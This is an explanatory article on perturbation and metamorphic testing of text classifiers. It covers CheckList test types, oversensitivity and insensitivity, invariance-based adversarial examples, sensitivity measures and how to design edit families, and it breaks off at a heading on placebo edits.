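# Testing text classifiers with synthetic perturbations: choosing edits, measuring sensitivity and interpreting the results

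## What a perturbation test asks of a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a score or label to a text. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, companies use them to sort customer messages by sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), and online platforms use them to find abusive comments. In a perturbation test, a tester edits a text in a controlled way and compares the classifier's output before and after the edit. If the tester replaces "Denver" with "San Jose" in a complaint about a lost suitcase, a sentiment classifier should give the same output. If the tester changes "the staff were helpful" to "the staff were not helpful", the output should change. The edit is called a perturbation, and it is synthetic because a person or program makes it for the test.

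Developers usually evaluate a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled texts kept out of training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes two limits of this method. Held-out texts often contain the same biases as the training texts, so accuracy on them can overstate how well the classifier will do in use. A single average also does not show where the classifier fails. A perturbation test is narrower because it tests one kind of change at a time.

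### Scores, thresholds and labels

In the simplest case, a classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns a score f(x), such as 0.83 for "this comment is toxic". A threshold turns the score into a label, so this comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. With more than two classes, the classifier usually returns a probability for each class, and the label is the most probable one. The tester or developer chooses the rule for turning scores into labels. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues tested two sentiment models that had only "positive" and "negative" classes, and created a third label by treating any probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral.

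The same description fits a fine-tuned model (a language model trained further on labelled examples), a language model that receives the classification task as a prompt, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the internal states of a larger model). Some prompted models return only a label, so the tester can see only whether the label flips, not how much the score changes. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it.

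Calling the classifier a function also implies that the same text always gets the same output. In deployed systems, this is true only if the serving settings stay fixed. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 classifiers from scratch and ran each on unchanged texts under different settings. The largest effect came from padding, the filler a serving system adds to make all texts in a batch the same length. Changing only the padded length changed about 10% of predicted labels. All of these changes were in classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, where the filler shifted the position number attached to each real word. No labels changed in classifiers built on BERT, another older model. Moving from full to reduced numerical precision changed about 1% of the labels from one type of GPT-2 classifier.

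In a perturbation test, an edit that lengthens a text may also change its padding, and part of the difference in output would then come from the serving system. Testers can avoid this by using the same fixed settings for both runs. When Kasa and colleagues repeated a run under identical settings, they got bit-for-bit identical scores.

### An edit and an expected relation

A perturbation test consists of an edit that turns a text x into a text x′ and a relation that should hold between f(x) and f(x′). For the city swap, the relation is equality. The idea comes from software engineering, where it addresses the oracle problem. Many programs have no practical oracle, meaning a procedure that determines whether the program's output is correct.

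Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that the reported path is the shortest. But if connections run in both directions, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, although the tester still does not know the right distance.

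The relation can also be an inequality. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) give the example of a search engine in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*: adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Their search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and their search for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. They call the first query the source test case and the second the follow-up test case.

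Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general form as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here R_i is a relation between inputs, and R_o is the relation that should hold between outputs when R_i holds. If R_i holds and R_o does not, the test reports a fault. One of their cases is from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. R_i was "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o was "the two labels are equal". A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for the paraphrase. If the paraphrase is good, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

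This is why perturbation tests can run on unlabelled text, which is cheap and plentiful. The tool that Cho and colleagues built needs only a model, a task prompt, a choice of relations and a list of texts. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), it can use far more data than ordinary testing because it needs no labels. Cho and colleagues also collected 191 relations from 44 papers. The most common output relation was that the two outputs should be equivalent, and the next was that they should differ.

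The borrowed method is weaker for language than for mathematics. A program that violates x² = (−x)² is certainly faulty, because the relation holds for every number, but the rule that a misspelling should not change the answer is only a guideline. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" into "apitpul", and a changed answer to that question is hardly the model's fault. Cho and colleagues checked by hand 967 violations reported for three language models from 2023 and 2024, and found that about 62% were real faults. Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms.

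The test can also miss errors. In about 27% of their test groups, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original text was wrong, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the edited text. The tester doesn't need to label each text but does have to make sure that each edit does what it should.

### The three test types in CheckList

CheckList, the method and software that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is the best-known adaptation of these ideas to text. Testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each.

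In a **minimum functionality test**, the tester writes simple texts with known labels, much as a programmer writes small tests for one part of a program. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. Templates with slots for the negation, the verb and the object produce many such sentences. The test needs labels, and strictly speaking it is not a perturbation test, because it does not compare predictions before and after an edit.

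In an **invariance test**, the tester makes an edit that should not change the prediction, such as replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so that tiny movements around a threshold did not count as faults.

In a **directional expectation test**, the tester makes an edit that should push the output in a known direction. For example, appending "You are lame." to a tweet directed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The test fails if the score rises by more than 0.1.

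Many tweets to airlines are already complaints, so the added insult often leaves the label at "negative" and only the score can reveal a fault. A classifier whose score does not move at all also meets that last expectation, so the test catches movement in the wrong direction but does not detect a classifier that fails to respond to the insult. The tester needs a stricter expectation to detect that, such as a specific new label. CheckList allows this too. For example, if two questions about the population of England are duplicates and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the label should become "not duplicate".

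Invariance and directional tests both work on unlabelled text, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on unlabelled airline tweets. All three commercial sentiment services they tested in 2019 failed some tests of each type.

### What the edit does to the true label

The output a tester should expect depends on the true label, which is the label competent human judges would give under the task's definition. A label-preserving edit keeps the true label, while a label-changing edit changes it to another known label. Whether an edit preserves or changes the label depends on the task. The city swap in the airline tweet and the country swap in the question pair both replace one place name with another, but the first preserves the label and the second changes it.

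Whether an edit changes the correct label can also depend on how fine the labels are. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise its sentiment. The review would still be positive if the only labels are positive and negative, but its rating on a five-point scale might change.

A third class of edits destroys the meaning of the text, so that it may have no correct label. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" alphabetically, which gives "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". If this is the hypothesis in an inference task, the premise neither entails nor contradicts it. The neutral label does not apply either, because it is a label for sentences, so the correct label is formally undefined.

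Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable classifier should agree with its earlier prediction only as often as expected by chance, and should be unsure, giving each of N classes a probability near 1/N.

As a check that the edits had destroyed meaning, crowd workers marked sentences as comprehensible or not. They marked about 94% of the sorted sentences and about 8% of the untouched ones as incomprehensible. This is good evidence that the sorted sentences were unreadable, but people can still label some unreadable texts. Most would call "film boring dreadful a" a negative review. Shuffling words is therefore a safer way to remove the label in inference, where the answer depends on how two sentences relate, than in sentiment analysis, where a single adjective can determine it.

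### The four possible outcomes

If meaning-destroying edits are set aside, the true label either stays or changes, and so does the classifier's output. That gives four outcomes.

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Invariance (wanted) | Oversensitivity (fault) |
| **True label changes** | Insensitivity (fault) | Correct response (wanted) |

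Both faults have had similar names in the literature since at least 2018. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) divided their edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". The first group included swapping two neighbouring words, and the second included changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee". In their terms, a system that responds to both of those sentences in the same way is over-stable. They studied systems that generate replies, but the distinction applies directly to classifiers. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) called a classifier's tendency to repeat the original label on an edited text "insensitivity", and measured it on cases where the edit had changed the correct label.

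The table can mislead because it compares changes without recording whether the classifier was right before the edit. Suppose a two-label classifier labels a positive review negative. The tester adds a "not" that makes the review truly negative, and the classifier outputs "negative" again. The table counts this as insensitivity, although the second answer is right. If the classifier had switched to "positive", the table would count this as a correct response, although both answers would be wrong. With three or more labels, the output could also change to a different label that is still wrong.

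For this reason, "correct response" should mean that the output moved to the new true label. Testers can remove most of the ambiguity by counting only the texts that the classifier got right before the edit, but this requires labelled text.

### What "robust" can mean

People often call a classifier robust when it does well on such tests, but the word has several definitions, which differ on what the classifier has to do. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, defines robustness as how accurately a model labels test data drawn from a different distribution than its training data. Researchers may create that difference with synthetic edits or find it in naturally occurring text. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) likewise describes robustness in terms of accurate and relevant responses to inputs that contain natural-language perturbations.

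An older, more mathematical definition concerns stability alone. Language models represent words as vectors, and a model is called locally robust if its output is the same everywhere within a small ball of radius ε around a text's vectors. *The King is Naked* (2021) presents this definition and a version that counts only the points in the ball that correspond to actual words. It objects that neither version guarantees that texts inside the ball keep their true label. Two words with opposite meanings can have nearby vectors, and a model that gives the same output for both is "robust" by this definition but insensitive in the sense of the table.

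Under any of these definitions, a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the edits and the texts. In their fairness tests, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial services always labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, and they concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail tests this simple. Similarly, a sentiment classifier that keeps its labels when testers swap cities in airline tweets is robust to that edit in those texts. Testers would need separate tests for typing errors or for city swaps in hotel reviews.

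## Why stability alone cannot show that a classifier is sound

A classifier that gives every text the same label passes every invariance test, because its output stays the same even if a tester swaps cities, adds typing errors or rewrites the whole text. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses such a constant classifier as an extreme case. A sound classifier's output follows the true label, but a constant classifier that labels the original text correctly gets every label-changing edit wrong.

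Accuracy on held-out data will often reveal that a constant classifier is poor. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) includes a toy problem in which a classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong on half the data. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on the original data, but small perturbations can make it wrong on every point. The constant classifier's error stays at one half, so it has the lower error under perturbation.

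Accuracy is a weaker safeguard when one class is rare. If 98 of every 100 messages are harmless, a classifier that always outputs "harmless" is 98% accurate and perfectly stable.

Jacobsen and colleagues also built a classifier that is nearly perfect on test data but still has both faults. It distinguishes points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures each point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and move some of its length into those 10 coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now measures a shorter distance and changes its output. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length in the same coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the output.

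Each fault occurs on only one of the spheres, so a tester who looked only for oversensitivity would find no fault on the inner sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a tester has to check accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a classifier fail. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds. In both definitions, O(x) is the true label of an input x, or the special value ⊥ if nobody can label x, such as a sentence with its words in alphabetical order. Both start from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly and require the edited input x* to be at most a distance ε from x.

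- In a **sensitivity-based** example, the output changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- In an **invariance-based** example, the output stays the same, f(x*) = f(x), although the true label has changed to another valid label: O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

These are oversensitivity and insensitivity with a limit on the size of the edit. The limit matters for the invariance-based kind because, without it, replacing a positive review with any unrelated negative review that the classifier gets wrong could count as an edit.

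Like local robustness, the first definition assumes that no edit of size ε or less changes the true label. If that holds, the classifier should be stable under all such edits, and invariance-based examples can exist only for larger ones. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the assumption fails for common measures of distance.

### Why no single radius avoids both faults

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. In symbols, where O(x) is the true label of x, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x). A distance that breaks this rule for any input is misaligned.

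Counting edited words is a simple way to measure the distance between texts, but it is misaligned with sentiment. Inserting "not" before "helpful" in the review "The staff were helpful" makes it negative, at a distance of only 1. The paraphrase "Employees there looked after us well" is still positive, but it is at distance 6 because it replaces all four words and adds two more.

Now suppose a developer makes the classifier keep its label under every edit of up to r words.

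1. If r is 0, the developer has guaranteed nothing, and the classifier may change its label on the paraphrase.
2. If r is between 1 and 5, the classifier has to label "The staff were not helpful" positive, which is wrong. It may still change its label on the paraphrase as well.
3. If r is 6 or more, the paraphrase is safe, but the classifier still has to get the negated sentence wrong.

The same argument works in general. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest edit that changes the true label of x. If the distance is misaligned at x, some label-preserving edit is larger than ε*(x). Stability within a radius smaller than ε*(x) does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same under that larger edit, and stability within a radius of ε*(x) or more means that the prediction stays the same even when an edit changes the true label.

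A classifier with a small radius of stability *may* be oversensitive, while one with a large radius *must* be insensitive. A perfect classifier is still possible, but no single radius can describe its behaviour, because it would respond to the single "not" and ignore the six-word paraphrase.

Other distance measures have a similar problem. If the tester compares only which words two texts contain, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are at distance zero, although they are different requests. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some paraphrases and some not. The best models of the time, trained on earlier datasets, scored below 40% on these pairs.

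Embeddings represent a text as a vector that is meant to capture its meaning, but they can place a sentence close to its negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared each sentence with its own negation and with a second sentence whose similarity people had rated. In one comparison, the sentence was closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 52% of cases, averaged over the embedding models. The second sentences were not all paraphrases, so this does not directly measure how often embeddings misrepresent meaning, but it suggests that these embeddings give more weight to topic and syntax than to negation.

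### A better distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself.

Anyone with an aligned distance can build a perfect classifier from one labelled example of each class, say one positive and one negative review. This nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new text the label of the closest example. If the new text is positive, alignment guarantees that the positive example is closer than the negative one, so the label is right. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two texts that get the same label and 1 between two texts that do not.

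Alignment is a very demanding condition, because it requires a positive restaurant review to be closer to a positive review of a vacuum cleaner than to its own negated version. A tester who works from a list of specific edits does not need such a strong condition, because people can check whether each edit kept the label. The lemma counts against guarantees of the form "stable within distance ε", which mostly cover inputs that nobody has looked at.

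Generating label-changing edits by program presents a similar obstacle. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note that a program that can reliably move a text from one label to another usually needs a model that can already do the task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, used both meaning-preserving and meaning-altering edits, but reports that it was hard to specify general procedures for producing the meaning-altering edits and their new correct answers. Stability is easier to test at scale, so testers can easily end up measuring only that.

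### A certified image model that people disagreed with

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. At the time, it was the only dataset on which researchers could train image models to be stable under large perturbations. Researchers had proved that one such model would output the right digit for 87% of the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

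The team altered images of digits within that limit, trying to turn each digit into another. A program produced 100 of these images, and one author made 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled samples of them mixed with untouched digits. The certified model's labels matched theirs on about 60% of the automated images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones.

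The automated figure is higher partly because many of the program's edits failed. At least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit for only 37 of the 100 automated images, compared with 88% of the hand-made ones. The model kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated images. The proof correctly showed that the model was stable, but the digit in the picture had often changed.

Other models designed to resist perturbations had the same problem as the certified model. On the automatically generated images that changed people's labels at the 0.4 limit, five such models agreed with people between 8% and 27% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary model. The team also trained a series of models for stability over different radii, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

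Tramèr and colleagues use a toy dataset to explain why these models did so well on ordinary test images. One feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the label in general, but it almost always matches the label in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on nearly all of that data, even if an attacker moves every feature by up to 0.99. Yet moving the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 can change the true label without affecting the classifier's output.

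In MNIST, the second feature may be the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well. This case is worse than the constant classifier, because a model can have high accuracy and proven stability and still miss changes that people see at once.

These 2020 results come from simple images, and pixel changes are a poor model of edits to language. But the argument applies whenever the distance used to measure edits doesn't track changes in the correct label, and text models trained to ignore synonym swaps can show a related weakness on antonyms.

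### How much sensitivity a task needs

A stability score is hard to interpret because tasks differ in how often a small change should alter the label. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) provides a way to measure this. It starts with functions that map a string of n bits, each 1 or −1, to one of two values. The sensitivity of such a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually. A constant function has sensitivity 0. The parity function, which returns whether the number of negative bits is even or odd, has sensitivity n because every flip changes the output.

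For text, Hahn and colleagues replace single bits with groups of words, and flips with likely substitutions. Let f give a score between −1 and +1, and let P be a set of word positions in a text x. The sensitivity of f to P is the variance of the score when the words at P vary and the other words stay fixed:

s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) | X agrees with x outside P )

To get the block sensitivity of the whole text, they split it into non-overlapping groups, add up the sensitivities, and take the split with the largest total:

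bs(f, x) = max over all splits P₁, …, Pₖ of Σᵢ s(f, x, Pᵢ)

Block sensitivity is roughly the number of separate places in a text where a change made on its own could flip the label. The variance accounts for how likely each substitution is. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a language model used to replace one adjective produced words such as "brilliant" and "charming", so the estimated sensitivity at that position was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", its replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "honest", and the sensitivity was 0.58. Over the whole text, block sensitivity was 0.93 for the first review and 1.88 for the second.

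Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks, using the language model XLNet to generate substitutions and another, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each task, to produce most of the labels. Sentiment analysis and other simple classification tasks mostly had values below 3. Tasks that need reasoning, such as inference and working out what a pronoun refers to, had the highest averages. One inference example paired a premise about Steve Jobs leaving Apple with the hypothesis "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". They found five separate places where a change could break the entailment, for example by replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the hypothesis.

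Since a model supplied the labels, the high sensitivities for inference could have come from RoBERTa's oversensitivity. To check this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the edited versions of 60 sentiment texts and 30 inference texts. Sensitivities computed from the human labels correlated with the model's at 0.85 for sentiment and 0.91 for inference. The human labels gave somewhat lower sensitivities for inference, but the gap between the two tasks remained.

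The right amount of sensitivity therefore depends on the task. If a tester replaces random phrases with plausible alternatives, a sound inference classifier should change its label more often than a sound sentiment classifier. A low flip rate that is reassuring for the sentiment classifier could therefore be a sign of a problem in the inference classifier.

Hahn and colleagues also found a stable classifier that had not learned its task. A BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network, did no better than chance on the inference task, and its block sensitivity was about 0.5 on every input. It would have ranked above RoBERTa for stability. Some classifiers are stable because of how they are built. Hahn and colleagues prove that if a classifier averages features of single words or short phrases and applies a smooth function to the result, its block sensitivity has an upper limit that does not rise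 with the length of the text.

Matching the task's overall sensitivity does not show that a classifier is sound either. A classifier that changed its label when city names changed but ignored negation could be wrong on both kinds of edit and still have about the right overall sensitivity.

### What a clean set of results can support

Gardner and colleagues argue that even if a classifier correctly labels every text in a test with both label-preserving and label-changing edits, this does not confirm that it is sound. They were writing about contrast sets, small groups of near-identical texts that experts write by hand, usually with different true labels. In one example, the claim is "Should uniforms be worn at school", and a comment opposes it by complaining that uniforms emphasise social divisions. If an expert changes "worn" to "banned", the same comment supports the claim.

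Errors on such a set show that a classifier does not follow the true labels around that text, but a classifier that makes no errors may still fail on a similar text outside the set, because experts cannot label every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power" and say the same of ordinary test sets and input perturbations.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) examines a common check for shortcuts in inference datasets, in which researchers train a model on the hypothesis alone. If the model does well, the labels must be partly predictable without the premise, which is a flaw in the dataset. Feng and colleagues built a dataset that passes this check but is still trivial. They copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A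 model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, so the check finds no flaw, but a model that sees both parts can read the answer from the premise.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in SNLI, a widely used inference dataset. A model that saw only the hypothesis reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. Passing a check rules out only the flaw it tests for, and Feng and colleagues add that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

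A good reply to this argument is that testers can make a smaller claim. They can define a family of edits, draw from it at random, and estimate how often the classifier fails, rather than asking whether it is right on every nearby text. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) proposed this for neural networks in general in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, which estimates the probability that a network violates a property when inputs come from a stated distribution. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly defines robustness as a limit on the violation rate for random pairs of close inputs that are likely to occur in use. *Lumos* (2025) applies the idea to language models, with prompts drawn independently from a specified distribution.

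A clean result counts as evidence of a low failure rate when the tester draws edits at random from a defined family. Suppose the family is all swaps of one listed city for another in a fixed collection of airline complaints, and 300 random draws produce no failures. If the classifier failed on 1% of the family, 300 independent draws would all pass only about 5% of the time, so the tester can reasonably put the failure rate below about 1%.

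This answers Gardner and colleagues only for the family that the tester sampled. The estimate does not cover hotel reviews, cities missing from the list or any other kind of edit. *RoMA* (2021) points out, for a related measure, that a tester can compute the probability for any input distribution, so the figure means little unless the tester names the distribution. Sampling also cannot show that there are no failures. When Webb and colleagues' method finds no violation, it provides only a statistical estimate that none exists.

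The draws also have to be random and independent. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which bounds the share of harmful texts that a classifier misses, states this requirement as a formal assumption. Three hundred edits of the same three complaints would not satisfy it for the whole collection. Expert-written contrast sets do not satisfy it either, because the experts choose which variations to write.

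A classifier that gives every text the same label would also pass all 300 city swaps, and the 1% bound would hold for it too. To rule out such a classifier, the tester needs a second random sample, drawn from a family of edits that change the correct label, such as negating the main complaint. The classifier would fail on every edited text whose original it had labelled correctly.

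## Choosing and making the edits

Before a tester can draw edits at random from a family, somebody has to define the family and say how the classifier should respond to each edit in it. The work goes best in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the test should support or refute.
2. List the ways in which texts vary in use.
3. State the expected response to each edit under the task's definition.
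4. Choose the type and strength of the edits.
5. Add controls.
6. Fix the edits before seeing any output from the classifier.

A claim must be more specific than "the classifier is robust" to suggest an edit. For example, "the classifier finds refund requests whether or not the customer writes the word 'refund'" names the task, the texts and what varies. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset creators to list the phenomena that characterise the task before changing any text. CheckList provides a starting list of ten abilities, including understanding the order of events and who did what to whom.

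The best source for the list of variations is a few hundred real texts. Customers on phones drop apostrophes and capitals, and people who paste from an email bring in stray line breaks. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM library of 68 ready-made edits and counts an edit as in scope if it keeps the meaning and a real user could produce it. The library's realistic typing errors therefore imitate keyboard slips, common misspellings and missed spaces. The list should also cover variation in meaning, such as customers who want a replacement or say they have already received a refund, because these cases supply the label-changing edits.

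The expected response to an edit can be the same label, a particular new label, any of a set of acceptable labels, or a rise or fall in the score. If two people who know the task's definition disagree about the expected response, the tester should clarify the definition or drop the edit.

An edit's strength is usually the share of the text it changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words by swapping letters, deleting letters or words, substituting synonyms and reordering nearby words. They were studying whether a classifier's explanations stay the same, but the same edits work equally well for testing labels. Stronger edits are more likely to change the true label by accident. Deleting 20% of a ten-word message removes two words, and one of them may be "not". When Tran's library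 deletes common function words, it keeps those that express negation, questions and logic.

The last step keeps the tester's choice of edits from biasing the results. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 10% of a family of edits, and their failures are unrelated. A tester tries the edits on classifier A and keeps only those it gets wrong. On the resulting set, A fails every time and B still fails 10% of the time, although they fail equally often on the full family. Gardner and colleagues warn that even seeing a model's outputs while writing edits biases the writer towards that model's quirks. They accept trying a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena are worth testing, provided that this is kept separate from the actual writing.

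Prompts for automated editing should also be settled before the full run. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used a language model to edit product reviews. He developed the prompts on 100 reviews for each type of edit, then froze them before a final check and the full run. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same pairs of original and edited texts, so differences between models could not come from differences between edits.

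### Families of edits and where they break

Researchers often sort edits by linguistic level. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, divided changes to image-search queries into lexical, syntactic and semantic classes. Their "semantic" class contains paraphrases and synonyms, which are meant to keep the meaning, so you can't tell from a class's name how a classifier should respond to its edits. Each class also has cases where the usual expected response is wrong.

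Edits to characters and formatting include typing errors, missing punctuation, extra spaces and changes of capitalisation. They usually preserve the label, but not always, because a small change can alter the meaning. Dropping the apostrophe turns "it's" into a different word, and swapping two neighbouring letters turns "cancel my trial" into "cancel my trail". Capitals can read as shouting. According to Cho and colleagues' catalogue, reversing the case of every letter should not change the sentiment, but writing the nouns and adjectives in capitals should strengthen it.

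Swapping in a synonym can change a sentence's meaning if the original word has several senses or the replacement is stronger. For example, "accusation" is a synonym of "charge", but not in "I dispute this charge on my card". CheckList can combine a dictionary of synonyms with a language model's suggestions to keep only words that fit the context.

Swapping a name or group fails when the text makes a claim about that person or group. Klein replaced the religious and sexual groups named in online comments, but "the baker discriminated against the gay couple" becomes a different claim if the couple is straight. Most of the swaps failed his checks, so he put the results in an appendix. A name swap also has to be complete. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), an edit that changed a person's gender had to cover pronouns, gendered nouns, titles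 and first names, even inside email addresses.

Syntactic edits change how a sentence is built:

- **Active and passive.** "The courier lost my parcel" can become "My parcel was lost by the courier". The shorter "My parcel was lost" omits the courier, which matters if the task is to find complaints about couriers. "My parcel never arrived" has no passive form.
- **Clause order.** Cho and colleagues list swapping the phrases around a joining word as an edit that keeps sentiment. But "The room was tiny, but I loved it" sounds warmer than "I loved the room, but it was tiny".
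- **Question form.** "Can I have a refund?" still asks for money, while "Do you give refunds?" asks about a policy.
- **Register.** "Kindly reimburse me" and "gimme my money back" make the same request, but a classifier that detects rudeness should treat them differently.

Edits to meaning include adding negation, substituting antonyms, changing quantifiers and swapping roles. Testers mostly use these edits to change the label, but the edits do not always produce the intended one. Negating a negative word may make a text neutral instead of positive. Changing "all the parcels were late" to "some of the parcels were late" still leaves a complaint. Swapping the names reverses the meaning of "Ana employs Ben" but does not change the meaning of "Ana is married to Ben".

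Some testers use negation in edits meant to preserve meaning, which is riskier. *PCS* (2025) counts double negation as a meaning-preserving edit and changes "strongly criticized" to "didn't weakly criticize". The edited phrase is also true if there was no criticism at all.

The last family of edits adds context, such as an irrelevant sentence. These edits fail when the added sentence turns out to be relevant. For example, *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) put "A family member came with me to the appointment" before medical cases as a neutral addition, but a doctor deciding whether a patient can manage at home might reasonably take that into account.

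### One edit under different tasks

Cho and colleagues' catalogue assigns an expected output to each combination of edit and task. For example, a change of tense should leave a sentiment label unchanged but should change the answer to a question. The sentiment rule has exceptions, because "The service was great" can imply that the service is no longer great.

The difference can also arise within a single text. Klein used restaurant reviews with separate labels for food and service. If an editor changes only the sentence about the food from praise to complaint, a food-sentiment classifier should change its label and a service-sentiment classifier should not. For the service classifier, food sentiment is a nuisance attribute, a property other than the target that may be correlated with it. Good food and good service often go together, so a classifier trained on such reviews may use one to predict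 the other.

### Changing the syntax and little else

To find out whether a classifier responds to syntax, the tester has to change a sentence's structure while keeping its words, length and fluency as close to the original as possible. This is hard to do with the passive. *PCS* changes a sentence saying that regulators "have sued Amazon" to say that "Amazon has been sued by" them, which adds two words, changes "have" to "has" and moves "Amazon" to the front. If the classifier's output changes, any of these could be the cause.

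Some edits keep the same words and change only their order. "Send back my money" can become "Send my money back", and "I want a refund because the kettle arrived broken" can become "Because the kettle arrived broken, I want a refund". In each pair, both versions are natural and equally long, so the order is almost the only difference.

Where the new structure needs extra words, the tester can build pairs of equal length. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) compared active and passive sentences in ten languages, with 200 pairs in each, and controlled length in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads. Counting tokens is better than counting words because it measures the length that the model actually processes. Another solution is a third version that changes only the length:

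- Active: "The courier damaged my parcel."
- Passive: "My parcel was damaged by the courier."
- Longer active: "The courier damaged my parcel this week."

The passive and the longer active sentence both have seven words, so if the score changes only for the passive, length alone is unlikely to explain the change.

To check that the two versions are equally fluent, the tester can ask readers to compare them, or compare the probabilities a language model assigns to them, and drop pairs with a large gap. Editing in both directions also helps. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), for example, rewrote active sentences as passive and passive ones as active. Edited sentences may be slightly smoother or clumsier than originals, so if every passive sentence is an edited one, the tester cannot separate the effect of the passive from the effect of editing.

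Some tests need edits that make the text less fluent. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) tested a probe that detects the noun-to-noun pattern, as in "day to day", by reordering the words. A probe that still detects the pattern must be relying on the words rather than their order. But most of the reordered sentences are ungrammatical, so a probe may reject them only for that reason. Tran and Rossetto avoided this problem by shuffling lists of keywords and leaving full sentences in order.

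### Placebo edits and matched controls

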